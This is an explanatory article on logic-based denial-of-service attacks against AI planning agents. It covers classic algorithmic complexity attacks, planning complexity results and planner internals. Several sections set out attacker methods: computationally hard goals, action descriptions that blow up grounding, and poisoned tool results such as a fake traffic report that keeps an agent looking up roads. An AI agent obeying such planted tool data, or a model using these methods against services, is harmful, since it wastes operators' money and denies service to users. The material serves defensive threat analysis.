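# Denial of service against AI planning agents through computationally hard requests

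## Planning agents, and how one request can exhaust them

A denial-of-service attack makes a computer system unusable for the people who rely on it. In the best-known form, flooding, the attacker sends more traffic than the machine can process, so ordinary requests have to wait. Planning agents, which are programs that work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal, can also be overwhelmed by a single valid request, because planning for some goals takes enough computation to occupy the agent for hours or fill its memory. This kind of attack is logic-based, meaning that it depends on the content of the request rather than the number of requests.

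### A delivery service as the running example

Suppose a delivery service has 3 trucks, 10 locations and 10 packages. Users say where they want packages to end up, and the service works out what the trucks should do. This is a planning task, which consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. The initial state records where everything is, such as truck 1 at the depot and package 4 at the harbour. The three types of action are driving a truck from one location to another, loading a package and unloading a package. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which hold afterwards. For example, truck 1 can load package 4 at the harbour only if both are there, and afterwards the package is in the truck. The goal is a condition on the final state, such as "packages 1 to 5 are at the airport", and doesn't specify which actions achieve it.

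A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal holds. A planner is a program that takes a planning task and searches for a plan. It searches the state space, which consists of all the situations the task can describe and the actions that link them. The example is simplified so that any truck can drive directly between any two locations and carry any number of packages. Even so, its state space contains about 138 trillion situations.

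A planner doesn't have to visit them all. If any plan will do, one truck can fetch and deliver the packages one after another (drive, load, drive, unload), which takes at most 40 actions for ten packages. Researchers call the search for any acceptable plan satisficing planning. Asking for the plan with the fewest actions is much harder to satisfy, because the planner must also prove that no shorter plan exists. Finding a plan and proving that no better one exists is called optimal planning. The two requests differ by only a few words, and both are reasonable to make of a delivery company. The one-at-a-time method also depends on the example's lenient rules. If the trucks have limited fuel, they may run out while fetching packages one at a time, so finding any plan at all can take substantial search.

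### Three kinds of planning agent

The oldest kind of agent is a classical planner on its own. It receives the planning task in a formal notation and explores the state space, usually choosing the next state with a heuristic that estimates how far each state is from the goal. Good heuristics are why planners routinely solve large tasks. A hard instance is an input that takes a given solver far longer than other inputs of the same size. In planning, it is often a task on which the heuristic guides the search poorly.

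A newer design puts a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, in front of a solver. The user writes "get everything to the airport and use as little fuel as you can", the model translates this into a formal goal, and the solver searches for a plan. Someone who doesn't know planning notation can now trigger the solver's worst case in plain English. Translating a goal takes roughly the same amount of computation whether the goal is easy or very hard to solve, so an operator who monitors only the language model's usage would notice nothing unusual.

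In the third design, the language model does the planning itself. It generates reasoning tokens, the units of text it works through before its final answer, and acts through an agent loop: the model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result returns to the model. Each request therefore consumes tokens and may consume tool calls. A language model can stop early with a wrong plan, so a task that is hard for a classical planner does not necessarily use many of either. Attackers have other ways to keep a model reasoning or calling tools. If one of the tools is a classical planner, the agent is also vulnerable to requests that are hard for that planner.

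### Algorithmic complexity attacks

Security researchers knew the general form of the problem long before language-model agents existed. An algorithmic complexity attack denies service by sending a program inputs that trigger its worst-case running time, rather than by flooding it with traffic. Crosby and Wallach (2003) presented it as a new class of attack in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* and demonstrated it on hash tables, which are among the most common data structures in software.

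A hash table stores items so that a program can find them again quickly. The program converts each item, say a string of text, into a number and uses the number to pick one of many buckets. If the items spread evenly, each bucket holds only a few, and inserting an item takes about the same short time however many are already there. Items that land in the same bucket form a list, and to check whether a new item is already present the program has to walk along that list. If all *n* items land in one bucket, the program makes

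0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1) = *n*(*n* − 1)/2

comparisons. For 90,000 items that is about 4 billion.

Random items almost never all fall into the same bucket. With *b* buckets and *n* items, the probability is (1/*b*)^(*n*−1). But an attacker who knows the hash function can choose items that do. For the programming language Perl, Crosby and Wallach searched for eight-letter strings that return the hash function to its starting value of zero, and found 46 in half an hour on a 450 MHz processor. Any chain of these strings also hashes to zero, so chaining three at a time gave them 46³, about 97,000, colliding strings. Inserting 90,000 of these, roughly two megabytes of text, into a Perl hash table took 6,506 seconds. Strings of the same length built to collide in a different version of Perl took under 2 seconds.

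Slow regular expressions are the other classic case. A regular expression is a pattern that a program matches against text, for instance to check that an email address looks plausible. Many matching engines work by backtracking, which means that when one way of fitting the pattern to the text fails, they go back and try another. If a pattern repeats a part that already contains a repetition, the engine can divide a run of *n* identical letters into groups in 2^(*n*−1) ways. If the text then ends in a character the pattern forbids, a simple engine tries every division before it reports failure. For 25 letters that makes about 17 million attempts, and each further letter doubles the number. This can happen without an attacker, as it did in 2019, when a slow pattern took down the web firewall of Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic for other sites.

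Hash-table processing time grows with the square of the input size, so an attacker has to send tens of thousands of items to cause a noticeable slowdown. Regular-expression backtracking time grows exponentially, so a few dozen characters are enough. Planning time also grows exponentially in the worst case, so a single request is a realistic threat.

Crosby and Wallach's attack on Bro, a program that watches a network for intruders, shows how much less traffic this kind of attack needs than flooding does. On their test machine, Bro could process about 1,200 ordinary connection-opening packets per second, or about 400 kilobits per second, so flooding it would have taken more than that. Their crafted packets overwhelmed it at 16 kilobits per second, a twenty-fifth of that traffic and less than a dial-up modem could carry. In the most effective run at that rate, Bro dropped 71% of the traffic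 it was supposed to inspect.

Both classic attacks can be prevented with a better algorithm. Crosby and Wallach recommended universal hashing, in which the program picks its hash function at random when it starts, so that nobody outside can compute collisions in advance. For regular expressions, some engines never backtrack and run in time proportional to the length of the text. In both cases, the input was slow to process only because the programmer had picked a vulnerable algorithm. Crosby and Wallach contrasted this with operations that inherently require a lot of computation, such as the decryption a web server performs when it opens a secure connection. Planning looks much more like the decryption. Better planners shrink the set of hard instances, but no known planner is fast on every task, and there are strong mathematical reasons not to expect one.

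The remaining defence Crosby and Wallach proposed is to detect worst-case behaviour as it happens and respond to it. They found an early example in Dan Bernstein's domain name server, which gives up on a lookup after following a list for 100 entries. Such limits help only if the designer puts them in the right place. They also relay Florian Weimer's finding that 400 packets per second could overload a four-processor Linux server even though the table under attack had a size limit.

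### How much one request is worth to an attacker

The amplification factor measures how effective a hostile input is. It is the victim's cost on that input divided by the victim's cost on a comparable ordinary one, where "comparable" means about the same size and sent to the same service. Crosby and Wallach's measurements give very different values for three programs with the same underlying flaw:

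| Program under attack | Time on hostile input | Time on ordinary input | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perl 5.6.1, 90,000 strings | 6,506 seconds | under 2 seconds | over 3,250 |
| Bro, about 64,000 packets | 44.50 minutes | 0.86 minutes | about 52 |
| Squid (a web cache), about 143,000 addresses | 14.57 minutes | 10.55 minutes | about 1.4 |

The Perl test only filled a hash table, so it shows the full slowdown. Squid spends most of its time on other work, and Crosby and Wallach conceded that their result there was no "smoking gun". A planner is closer to the Perl test, because it mostly searches.

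The factor also depends on which resource is measured. A request may multiply running time by a thousand and memory by ten, or the reverse. If resource use grows exponentially with the size of the input, the factor has no fixed upper limit. It keeps rising with larger inputs, and each run continues until the planner finishes, the machine runs out of memory, or someone stops it.

Suppose the delivery service runs four planners side by side, an ordinary request takes one second, and the operator stops every run after ten minutes. The amplification factor in time is then at most 600. Four hostile requests every ten minutes can still keep all four planners busy, displacing 2,400 ordinary requests. Any limit on the number of requests that is loose enough for real customers would also allow an attacker to send four in ten minutes.

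### What the attacker controls, pays and destroys

The attacker in this threat model cannot change the agent's code and has no special access to its machines. He sends valid input, or places it where the agent will read it. Depending on the service, he may control any of these:

- The goal. Every user of the delivery service has this much control, and for optimal planning it can be enough.
- The objects. A customer who can register new packages or addresses decides how large the planning task becomes.
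- The action descriptions. If partner companies can add their own vehicles or handling steps, they define what the planner has to consider at each point in its search.
- The tool results. An agent that looks up traffic reports or web pages takes in text that strangers wrote. An attacker who controls such a page doesn't need an account with the service at all; he waits for an honest user's request to lead the agent there.

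A prudent defender assumes that the attacker knows which planner he faces. Crosby and Wallach argued that any analysis of these attacks must assume the attacker has the source code. Many planners are open source anyway. The attacker can therefore test candidate tasks on his own computer until he finds one that the planner handles badly.

That search is most of the attacker's work, and he has to do it only once. Crosby and Wallach needed about an hour of computing to find colliding strings for two versions of Perl, and the same strings would have worked against every other copy of those versions. Sending the request costs almost nothing unless the service charges by the computation used. The attacker doesn't have to solve the planning task himself, and only needs to know that the planner can't solve it quickly.

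A hostile request first slows responses, as other requests queue behind it. It can do more damage if the planner stores every state it has visited, because the machine may run out of memory and other users' runs may fail too. The newer harm is financial, since many agents run on rented computers or on language models that charge by the token. A service that automatically adds machines under load will keep answering its customers while its costs rise.

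An honest customer with an awkward set of deliveries can accidentally submit the same hard instance as an attacker, and the planner cannot distinguish the two. This gives the operator a reason to judge requests by how much computation they need rather than by who seems to have sent them.

### Where current security lists place the problem

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its entry *Cost Harvesting* covers attempts to raise a victim's costs by driving an AI service beyond its normal load, and includes three narrower techniques. *Excessive Queries* covers flooding a service with normal or simple requests. *Resource-Intensive Queries* covers inputs built to need more computation, such as prompts that demand complex reasoning. MITRE warns that a few such queries may be harder to detect and block than a flood. *Agentic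 Resource Consumption* covers attacks on agents, the newest kind of target, in which the attacker plants instructions in a prompt or a tool's data to make an agent call tools needlessly or delegate work to itself endlessly.

A hard planning goal fits the category of resource-intensive queries, although none of the examples in that category involves a planner or any other solver. A poisoned traffic report that makes the delivery agent look up one road after another is agentic resource consumption. The parent entry focuses on financial harm, which fits an attacker who wants to run up a bill better than one who wants to stop the trucks on a particular morning. However, it also lists slow responses and unavailability among the effects.

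The other list that practitioners use comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. OWASP calls this risk "unbounded consumption", meaning that the application lets people use the model without adequate limits. The risk climbed from tenth place to sixth in the 2026 edition, published in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, which reprints OWASP's chart of the changes. No other risk on the list rose by as many places. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) links the rise to OWASP reframing the risk from denial of service to unequal cost. It quotes OWASP's description, which covers both the amplification factor and the attacker's own cost: "Attackers can trigger disproportionately expensive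 computation at negligible cost to themselves."

The new rank is weaker evidence about hard requests than it may look. OWASP (2026) says the edition draws on thousands of real incidents, but according to Invicti, those incidents account for a quarter of the ranking's weight and a vote among practitioners accounts for the rest. The category is also broad, covering plain flooding, the use of stolen access keys, and attempts to copy a model by querying it many times. The security company Forcepoint simulated one of OWASP's agentic scenarios, in which a poisoned source keeps giving an agent new topics to look up, but told SC Media it had not yet seen a real case.

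## Why planning can take exponential time

The figure of 138 trillion situations for the delivery service comes from a short multiplication. Each of the 3 trucks can be at any of 10 locations, which makes 10³ combinations. Each package can be at any of the 10 locations or inside any of the 3 trucks, so it has 13 possible positions, and 10 packages have 13¹⁰ combinations between them. The total is

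10³ × 13¹⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁴ states.

If a customer sends 20 packages instead of 10, the request grows by only ten lines, each giving one package's position and destination, but the state space grows to 10³ × 13²⁰ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ states. A planner that examined a million states per second would need a little over four years to examine every state for 10 packages and about 600 billion years for 20.

This growth is exponential, because each extra package multiplies the total by 13. Polynomial growth is much slower. For example, doubling the hash tables' input only quadruples their processing time.

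A task with a huge state space can still be easy. One truck can deliver 20 packages one after another in at most 80 actions, and a planner can find that plan after looking at a tiny fraction of the states. But computer scientists have good reasons to think that no planner can find such a shortcut for every task.

### Complexity classes

Complexity theory groups problems by how much time or memory a computer needs for them as the input grows. It mostly deals with yes-or-no questions. For satisficing planning the question is "Is there a plan?", and for optimal planning it is "Is there a plan that costs at most *k*?" These classes matter for planning:

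- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME and NEXPTIME are the counterparts of P and NP with exponential time in place of polynomial time.
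- EXPSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

Each class includes all the problems in the classes listed before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a computer can translate every other problem in the class into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

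Nobody has proved that P is smaller than PSPACE, although nearly everyone in the field assumes it. However, mathematicians have proved that EXPTIME-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution.

### How simple actions have to be before planning becomes easy

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a propositional STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. STRIPS is an early notation for actions with preconditions and effects. A propositional task lists every fact and action individually, and each fact, such as "package 4 is at the harbour", is either true or false.

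Polynomial memory is enough to decide whether a plan exists, even though the plan itself may be exponentially long. With *n* facts there are 2^*n* possible states, and a shortest plan has fewer than 2^*n* steps, since a longer one would visit some state twice and the planner could cut out the loop. Bylander's procedure tries every possible halfway state and checks whether a plan exists for each half, splitting each half in the same way until the two ends are one action apart. This takes about *n* levels of halving, and the procedure has to store only a few states at each level. Its running time can grow to roughly 2^(*n*²), far more than it would take to visit every state once. Practical planners avoid this by storing the states they have seen, which takes more memory.

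Planning stays PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions, both requiring a fact to be true, and at most two effects. The delivery service's actions fit these limits. Loading a package, for example, has two preconditions, and it makes one fact true (the package is in the truck) and one false (the package is at its old location). So an operator who allowed only such actions would still have no guarantee that planning would be fast.

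*Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports that planning is PSPACE-complete even when each action has only two preconditions and one effect, if preconditions may also require facts to be false. With one precondition and one effect, planning is NP-hard, but its exact complexity class is unknown. Edelkamp and colleagues used a solver to find how long the shortest plan for a task with such actions can be. The maximum is 29 actions with five facts, close to the limit of 31 for any five-fact task. With six facts, a computation that took about two weeks on one processor core found a maximum of only 39, where the limit is 63. This may mean that shortest plans in this class never become exponentially long, but two results are too few to establish it.

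Bylander found three restrictions under which a planner can always decide in polynomial time whether a plan exists:

- Actions have no preconditions.
- Each action has at most one precondition, and the number of conditions in the goal has a fixed limit.
- Preconditions only require facts to be true, and each action has a single effect.

A program can easily test whether a task meets one of these restrictions, but few useful tasks do. Loading a package violates all three. If actions can make facts true but never false, deciding whether a plan exists is NP-complete. A shortest plan then has at most as many steps as there are facts, so a program can check it quickly.

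Finding the shortest plan can be hard even where finding some plan is easy. Stacking toy blocks is the standard example. A planner can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian compared two versions of this task in *On the Complexity of Domain-Independent Planning*. If a block can only move between a stack and the table, each block needs zero, one or two moves, and the length of the shortest plan is the sum of these. If blocks can also move directly from one stack to another, deciding whether a plan of a given length exists becomes NP-complete. The extra moves allow shorter plans, but the planner now has to work out which blocks can move directly between stacks instead of going to the table first.

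### A planning task can imitate a computer

Planning is PSPACE-complete because a planning task can describe the workings of any computer with limited memory. The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. It has a strip of cells that each hold one symbol, a head over one cell, and an internal state. A table of rules determines what the machine does next. One rule might be "in state 5, on reading an A, write a B, move right and go to state 7".

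Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Planning and Optimization B7. Computational Complexity of Planning*, translate such a machine into a planning task as follows:

1. The facts record the machine's internal state, the position of the head and the symbol in each cell.
2. The initial state describes the machine just before it starts, with its input written on the strip.
3. For each rule and each cell there is one action. Its preconditions are the situation in which the rule applies at that cell, and its effects are the changes that the rule makes.
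4. The goal is that the machine reaches its accepting state, which means that it has answered yes.

The task has a plan exactly when the machine outputs yes. Bylander's version splits each step of the machine into three smaller actions so that each action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

The translation stays small even when the computation is very long. A machine with 20 internal states, 3 symbols and 1,000 cells becomes a task with about 4,000 facts and at most 60,000 actions. The machine can be in more than 10⁴⁸¹ configurations, and it may pass through a great many of them before it halts. The planner has at most one action to choose from at each point, so the difficulty comes from predicting the outcome of an arbitrary computation rather than from the number of options. A planner that could always predict such outcomes quickly could solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

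An attacker can therefore put any hard computation that fits in the available memory into a planning request, if the service lets him express it. A partner company that supplies its own action descriptions can do this directly. Customers who control only the objects, their starting positions and the goal may also be able to do it, since Erol and colleagues proved that some fixed sets of actions are enough for PSPACE-hard tasks. The lenient delivery service's actions aren't such a set, because one truck can always carry out the deliveries one by one.

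### Parameters, uncertainty and numbers

Real planning languages describe general actions, such as loading package *p* onto truck *t* at location *l*, and the planner fills in the parameters. With 10 packages, 3 trucks and 10 locations, this one description stands for 10 × 3 × 10 = 300 specific actions. If requesters can write actions with any number of parameters, the number of specific actions can grow exponentially with the length of the request.

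Erol and colleagues worked out what this does to the complexity of deciding whether a plan exists. Their results, which include Bylander's for actions without parameters, are as follows:

| What actions can do | No parameters | Parameters, actions fixed in advance | Parameters, actions part of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make facts true or false | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE, and complete for some sets of actions | EXPSPACE-complete |
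| Only make facts true, but may require a fact to be false | NP-complete | NP, and complete for some sets of actions | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Only make facts true, and only require facts to be true | P | P | EXPTIME-complete |

The difference between the last two columns matters most for a service that accepts requests from strangers. Planning stays within PSPACE if the operator's engineers write all the actions, but the worst case rises to EXPSPACE if outsiders can add actions with parameters. Even the case in the bottom row, which is easy in the other columns, then provably takes exponential time.

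When the actions are part of the request, plans can also become doubly exponential in length, on the order of 2^(2^*n*) steps. Deciding whether any plan exists is then EXPSPACE-complete, but deciding whether there is one of at most *k* steps is only NEXPTIME-complete. Writing *k* in the request limits plans to exponential length, which excludes the longest ones.

All of these results assume that the agent knows where everything is and that every action works as described. Suppose instead that loading a package sometimes fails. Helmert and Röger list how hard planning then becomes for tasks without parameters. If the agent sees the result of each action, deciding whether some strategy always works is EXPTIME-complete. If it sees nothing, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, because the planner has to keep track of every state the world might be in. With five facts there are 32 states, but more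 than four billion sets of states. If the agent sees only some things, its strategy must also branch on what it observes, and the problem becomes complete for doubly exponential time.

Numerical quantities can make planning harder than uncertainty does. If a task includes quantities with no upper limit, such as money or distance travelled, most versions of the planning problem are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly for every task. A fuel tank with 100 possible levels does not cause this problem, because it only adds one more variable with 100 possible values.

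### Hard searches and long answers

A planning task can take exponential time either because a short plan is hard to find or because the only plans are extremely long, and these two causes need different defences.

The satisfiability problem (SAT) shows how a short plan can be hard to find. SAT involves deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions called clauses, such as "*x*₁ is true, or *x*₂ is false, or *x*₃ is true". When each clause has three terms, the problem is called 3-SAT and is NP-complete. In *Time and Space Bounds for Planning*, Bäckström and Jonsson turn a 3-SAT problem into a planning task. Some actions permanently set a variable to true or false. Others tick off a clause once one of its terms holds. The goal is to tick off every clause.

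For 50 variables and 200 clauses, this makes a task with 300 facts and 700 actions. If the task has a plan, it has one with at most 250 steps, and checking that plan takes almost no time. But to find it, the planner may have to consider a large share of the 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) ways to set the variables.

The Tower of Hanoi is the opposite case. The puzzle has *n* discs of different sizes stacked on one of three pegs, and the player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Before the largest disc can move, the other *n* − 1 discs must all go to the spare peg, and afterwards they must all move again to end up on top of it. If *T*(*n*) is the number of moves for *n* discs, then

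*T*(*n*) = 2*T*(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2^*n* − 1.

Anyone who knows the rule can solve the Tower of Hanoi perfectly without search. But with 40 discs, the shortest plan has about 1.1 trillion moves and would take 11 terabytes to write down at ten bytes per move. Even a perfect planner would fail because the output is too long. Erol and colleagues point out that the length of the plan is easy to compute even when the plan is exponentially long.

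Jonsson and Bäckström found a class of tasks that behave like this in *Tractable Plan Existence Does Not Imply Tractable Plan Generation*. One example is a row of *n* switches, all off at the start. Switch 1 can be flipped at any time. Every later switch can be flipped only when the switch just before it is on and all switches before that one are off. The goal is to have only the last switch on. With three switches, the shortest plan flips them in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1. With *n* switches, the shortest plan takes 2^*n* − 1 flips.

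For every task in this class, their algorithm decides in polynomial time whether a plan exists. It takes one fact at a time, starting with a fact that doesn't depend on any others, and works out whether that fact can change. A service could therefore correctly find that a request is solvable, accept it, and then spend days writing out the plan. Jonsson and Bäckström's planner can output the beginning of a plan before finishing the rest, so a planning agent could start moving trucks before it has a complete plan. Deciding whether there is a plan within a given length is NP-hard for these tasks, so the quick check doesn't cover requests that set a length limit.

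Some long plans have short descriptions. The instructions for 40 discs can refer to those for 39, which refer to those for 38, and so on. Bäckström and Jonsson report that a planner can produce such a compressed plan in polynomial time for every task in the switch puzzle's class, but they don't expect useful compression to exist for planning in general. Compression also shortens only the written plan, so an agent that carries it out still has to make every move.

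Limiting plan length rules out very long plans, but finding a short plan can still be hard. In *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal*, Bäckström and Jonsson (2011) showed that planning drops from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete when the size of the request grows with the length of the plan it allows and each step is easy to check. A 1,000-step limit would protect a service from the Tower of Hanoi with 40 discs, but not from the SAT task, whose plan has at most 250 steps.

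### How fast the best possible planner could be

Complexity classes don't give running times. To say how slow planning must be, researchers rely on two unproven conjectures about SAT.

The exponential time hypothesis is that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT with *n* variables in time 2^*o*(*n*), where *o*(*n*) is any function that grows more slowly than *n*, such as √*n*. This would mean the running time must be at least 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c* above zero, but the hypothesis doesn't give a value for *c*. With 100 variables, 2^(*cn*) is about 1.07 if *c* is 0.001 and about 10³⁰ if *c* is 0.999.

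Let *k*-SAT be the version of SAT with at most *k* terms in each clause, and let *s_k* be the greatest lower bound on the constants δ for which some algorithm solves *k*-SAT in time 2^(δ*n*). The exponential time hypothesis is that *s_k* is above zero for every *k* from 3 upwards. The strong exponential time hypothesis adds that *s_k* approaches 1 as *k* grows. If this is true, no algorithm is much faster than trying all 2^*n* combinations when clauses can be long.

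For planning, Bäckström and Jonsson proved bounds that almost meet. They apply to tasks with *v* true-or-false facts in which each action changes at most a fixed number of facts. For every ε above zero, however small:

- a planner can find a cheapest plan in time 2^((1+ε)*v*), multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the task;
- no planner can even decide whether a plan exists in time 2^((1−ε)*v*), multiplied by such a polynomial, unless the strong exponential time hypothesis is false.

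A very simple planner achieves the upper bound. It builds a map of all 2^*v* states and runs Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. In general, each state could link directly to every other, giving 4^*v* links to examine. If only polynomially many actions are available in each state, the number of links stays close to 2^*v*. Bäckström and Jonsson expect this to hold for most natural planning problems, including logistics.

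For the lower bound, Bäckström and Jonsson use a planning task that counts in binary. Its facts are the digits of a number, and each action increases the number by one. Each number also represents one way to set the variables of a SAT problem. The counter can advance only if the current setting breaks at least one clause, so it stops at any setting that satisfies them all and reaches the end only if the SAT problem has no solution. If the SAT problem has *n* variables, the task needs just *v* = *n* + 1 facts, so a planner that was much faster than 2^*v* would also beat 2^*n* for SAT.

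The lower bound applies to deciding whether any plan exists, and the upper bound to finding an optimal one. In the worst case, therefore, accepting a suboptimal plan saves an operator almost no time. Faster hardware also helps very little. Ten extra facts multiply the worst-case time by 1,024, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more facts in the same time.

### From the worst case to an attack

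These results cannot be used to predict how long a typical request takes. Bäckström and Jonsson (2011) acknowledge that many researchers find complexity results disappointing or even irrelevant to planning. Most of the problems researchers use to test planners are NP-complete or easier, and many planners handle them well. Bylander also cites his own finding that most randomly generated tasks can be solved efficiently, under certain assumptions about how they are generated.

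A higher complexity class doesn't necessarily mean a longer running time. Richard Stearns argued in his Turing Award lecture that there is no reason to believe PSPACE-complete problems take more time than NP-complete ones. Bäckström and Jonsson describe later work that supports him, in which they and two colleagues constructed two families of planning tasks, one NP-complete and the other PSPACE-complete, with the same upper and lower bounds on running time. They conclude that for most planning problems the worst-case time is about the same as for SAT. An operator whose service handles NP-complete tasks therefore shouldn't expect the worst requests to finish sooner than if the tasks were PSPACE-complete.

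The classes also describe how the time or memory needed grows with the size of the task, so they can be misleading for tasks of a fixed size. In Erol and colleagues' full results, planning with a fixed set of actions without parameters takes constant time because the number of possible plans is constant, but there can still be far too many plans for any computer to check.

If an operator has only honest customers and his records show that requests taking hours are very rare, he could reasonably ignore the theory and tolerate the occasional one. But an attacker who wants to slow the service down can send the same hard request every time, so it no longer matters how rare hard tasks are among ordinary requests. The inputs that slowed the hash tables Crosby and Wallach attacked were also rare in ordinary use, but an attacker could choose them.

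The lower bounds imply that hard tasks exist for every planner, but they don't identify one that is small enough for a particular service to accept and slow enough to block it. An attacker has to find such a task and express it with the actions, objects and goals that the service lets him control. An operator can make this harder by letting users control less.

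## Where the time and memory go inside a planner

A planner does a good deal of work before it starts to search, so an attacker looking for a hard task has more than one part of it to aim at. Helmert (2011), in *The Fast Downward Planning System*, describes how a widely used research planner, Fast Downward, handles a task in three phases:

- Translation reads the task, fills in the parameters of the general actions and simplifies the result.
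- Knowledge compilation builds data structures for the search, such as one that quickly lists the actions possible in a given state.
- Search explores the state space until it finds a plan or proves that none exists.

Knowledge compilation always takes less time than translation, and less time than search on all but the most trivial tasks. An attacker would therefore target translation or search.

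### Reading the request

Planning tasks are usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a text notation for objects, actions and goals. Parsing time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text, so limiting the input size is enough to protect this step.

The next step, rewriting the task in a simpler form, is riskier. PDDL allows conditions with alternatives, such as "truck 1 or truck 2 is at the harbour", but many search methods need plain lists of facts that must all hold. A simple way to remove the alternatives is to write a separate action for each way of meeting the condition. An action with 20 two-way alternatives, which takes only a few lines of text, then becomes 2²⁰ actions, or about a million. Goals can contain alternatives too, so customers who can't write actions may still be able to cause similar growth.

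### Grounding

Grounding fills in the parameters of the general actions with specific objects. An action with *k* parameters has up to *n*^*k* instances if there are *n* objects.

The delivery service has 23 objects: 3 trucks, 10 locations and 10 packages. Its three general actions have three parameters each, so a planner that tried every object in every position would get 23³ = 12,167 instances of each action, or 36,501 in total. Type restrictions rule out most of these, since only a truck can drive, for example. This leaves 3 × 10 × 9 = 270 drives between different locations, 300 loads and 300 unloads, or 870 actions.

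With 23 objects, a single action with five untyped parameters has up to 23⁵ = 6,436,343 instances, about 7,400 times as many as the whole delivery service. Doubling the number of objects raises the maximum to about 206 million. At 100 bytes each, those instances would take up about 21 gigabytes, and many machines would run out of memory before the search began.

An action with five parameters is harmless if it restricts them well. Suppose a partner company adds an action that swaps two packages between two trucks at the same location. If the parameters are typed, and the two packages must differ from each other, as must the two trucks, the action has 10 × 9 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 5,400 instances.

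Helmert (2009), in *Concise finite-domain representations for PDDL planning tasks*, explains how Fast Downward's translator avoids listing useless combinations. It first turns each type into an ordinary precondition, such as "this object is a truck". Then it carries out a relaxed reachability analysis:

1. It starts with the facts that are true in the initial state.
2. It finds every specific action whose preconditions are all among the facts collected so far.
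3. It adds the facts that these actions make true, but never removes the facts that they make false.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing new appears.

Any action that hasn't appeared by then can never happen, so the planner leaves it out. Some impossible actions may remain, because the analysis treats a truck that has left the depot as still there.

Helmert's example has seven locations across two cities, three cars that can't leave their own city, a train that connects the cities, and two parcels. Four vehicles, two parcels and seven locations give 56 possible loading actions, but the analysis keeps only 26 because no vehicle can reach every location. It removes none of the delivery service's 870 actions, since any truck can drive anywhere. It also can't remove any instances of an action whose preconditions hold for every combination of objects, and a hostile partner company could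 write such an action.

Ordinary customers have less influence over grounding, and how much depends on what they can register. Each new package adds only 60 actions to the delivery service. Each new address adds more, because every drive action involves two addresses. With 1,000 addresses, the service has about 3 million drive actions and 60,000 load and unload actions.

*Grounding Planning Tasks Using Tree Decompositions and Iterated Solving* (Corrêa, Hecher and colleagues, 2023) reports that grounding has become a larger bottleneck in recent years. The paper's improved method can ground more tasks than the usual one, but most of the tasks it still can't ground are out of reach for any planner that grounds, so further improvements to grounding are unlikely to help with many more.

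### Planning without grounding

A lifted planner skips grounding and works directly with the general action descriptions. At each state, it works out which specific actions are possible. In any state of the delivery service, at most 57 of the 870 actions are possible: 9 drives for each truck, and up to 3 loads for each package if all the trucks and packages are in the same place. With 1,000 addresses, at most 3,027 of the 3 million are possible. But the planner has to repeat this work at every state it examines.

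In *Parallel Lifted Planning via Semi-Naive Datalog Evaluation*, Drexler, Joergensen and Seipp (2026) compared Fast Downward with two lifted planners, Powerlifted and their own Tyr. Each run was limited to ten minutes and 16 gibibytes of memory.

| Tasks | Fast Downward | Powerlifted | Tyr, one core | Tyr, best result on up to eight cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 902 hard-to-ground tasks | 605 solved | 679 solved | 751 solved | 781 solved |
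| 990 other benchmark tasks | 622 solved | 487 solved | 494 solved | 509 solved |

The hard-to-ground tasks include large logistics problems. On those that all the planners solved, Fast Downward took an average of 207 seconds and Powerlifted took 1.9. Switching to a lifted planner would therefore better protect an operator against hard-to-ground tasks, but the planner would probably solve fewer ordinary requests in the same time.

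Some planners ground only part of the task. *When both Grounding and not Grounding are Bad* (Filipe and Behnke, 2026) describes a way to do this for planners that use a SAT solver. These planners use the solver to check whether a plan of at most *L* steps exists, and increase *L* until one does. An earlier planner of this type, LiSAT, grounds nothing, but it has to link each step's preconditions to earlier steps that might have made them true. The number of pairs of steps grows with the square of *L*, from 4,950 pairs for 100 steps to 499,500 for 1,000, so someone could make a request to LiSAT computationally demanding just by choosing a goal that needs a long plan. Filipe and Behnke's method leaves the actions general but records the state at every step, so its SAT problem grows only in proportion to *L*. It did better than LiSAT in five of nine test domains.

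### Simplifying the task

After grounding, the delivery service has 160 facts: 30 about where trucks are, 100 about which package is at which location, and 30 about which package is in which truck. If every fact could be true or false independently, there would be 2¹⁶⁰ states, or about 10⁴⁸. Nearly all of them are impossible because they put a package in two places at once or nowhere.

Planners look for groups of facts in which at most one can be true at a time, and replace each group with a single variable. The 160 facts then become 13 variables, one for the position of each truck and package, and the number of states falls to 1.4 × 10¹⁴. In Helmert's two-city example, the same step reduces 34 billion apparent states to 11,616.

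This helps some planners much more than others. Helmert notes that a planner searching forward from the initial state never reaches the impossible states anyway, so it mainly gains a more compact way to store each state and better information for its heuristic.

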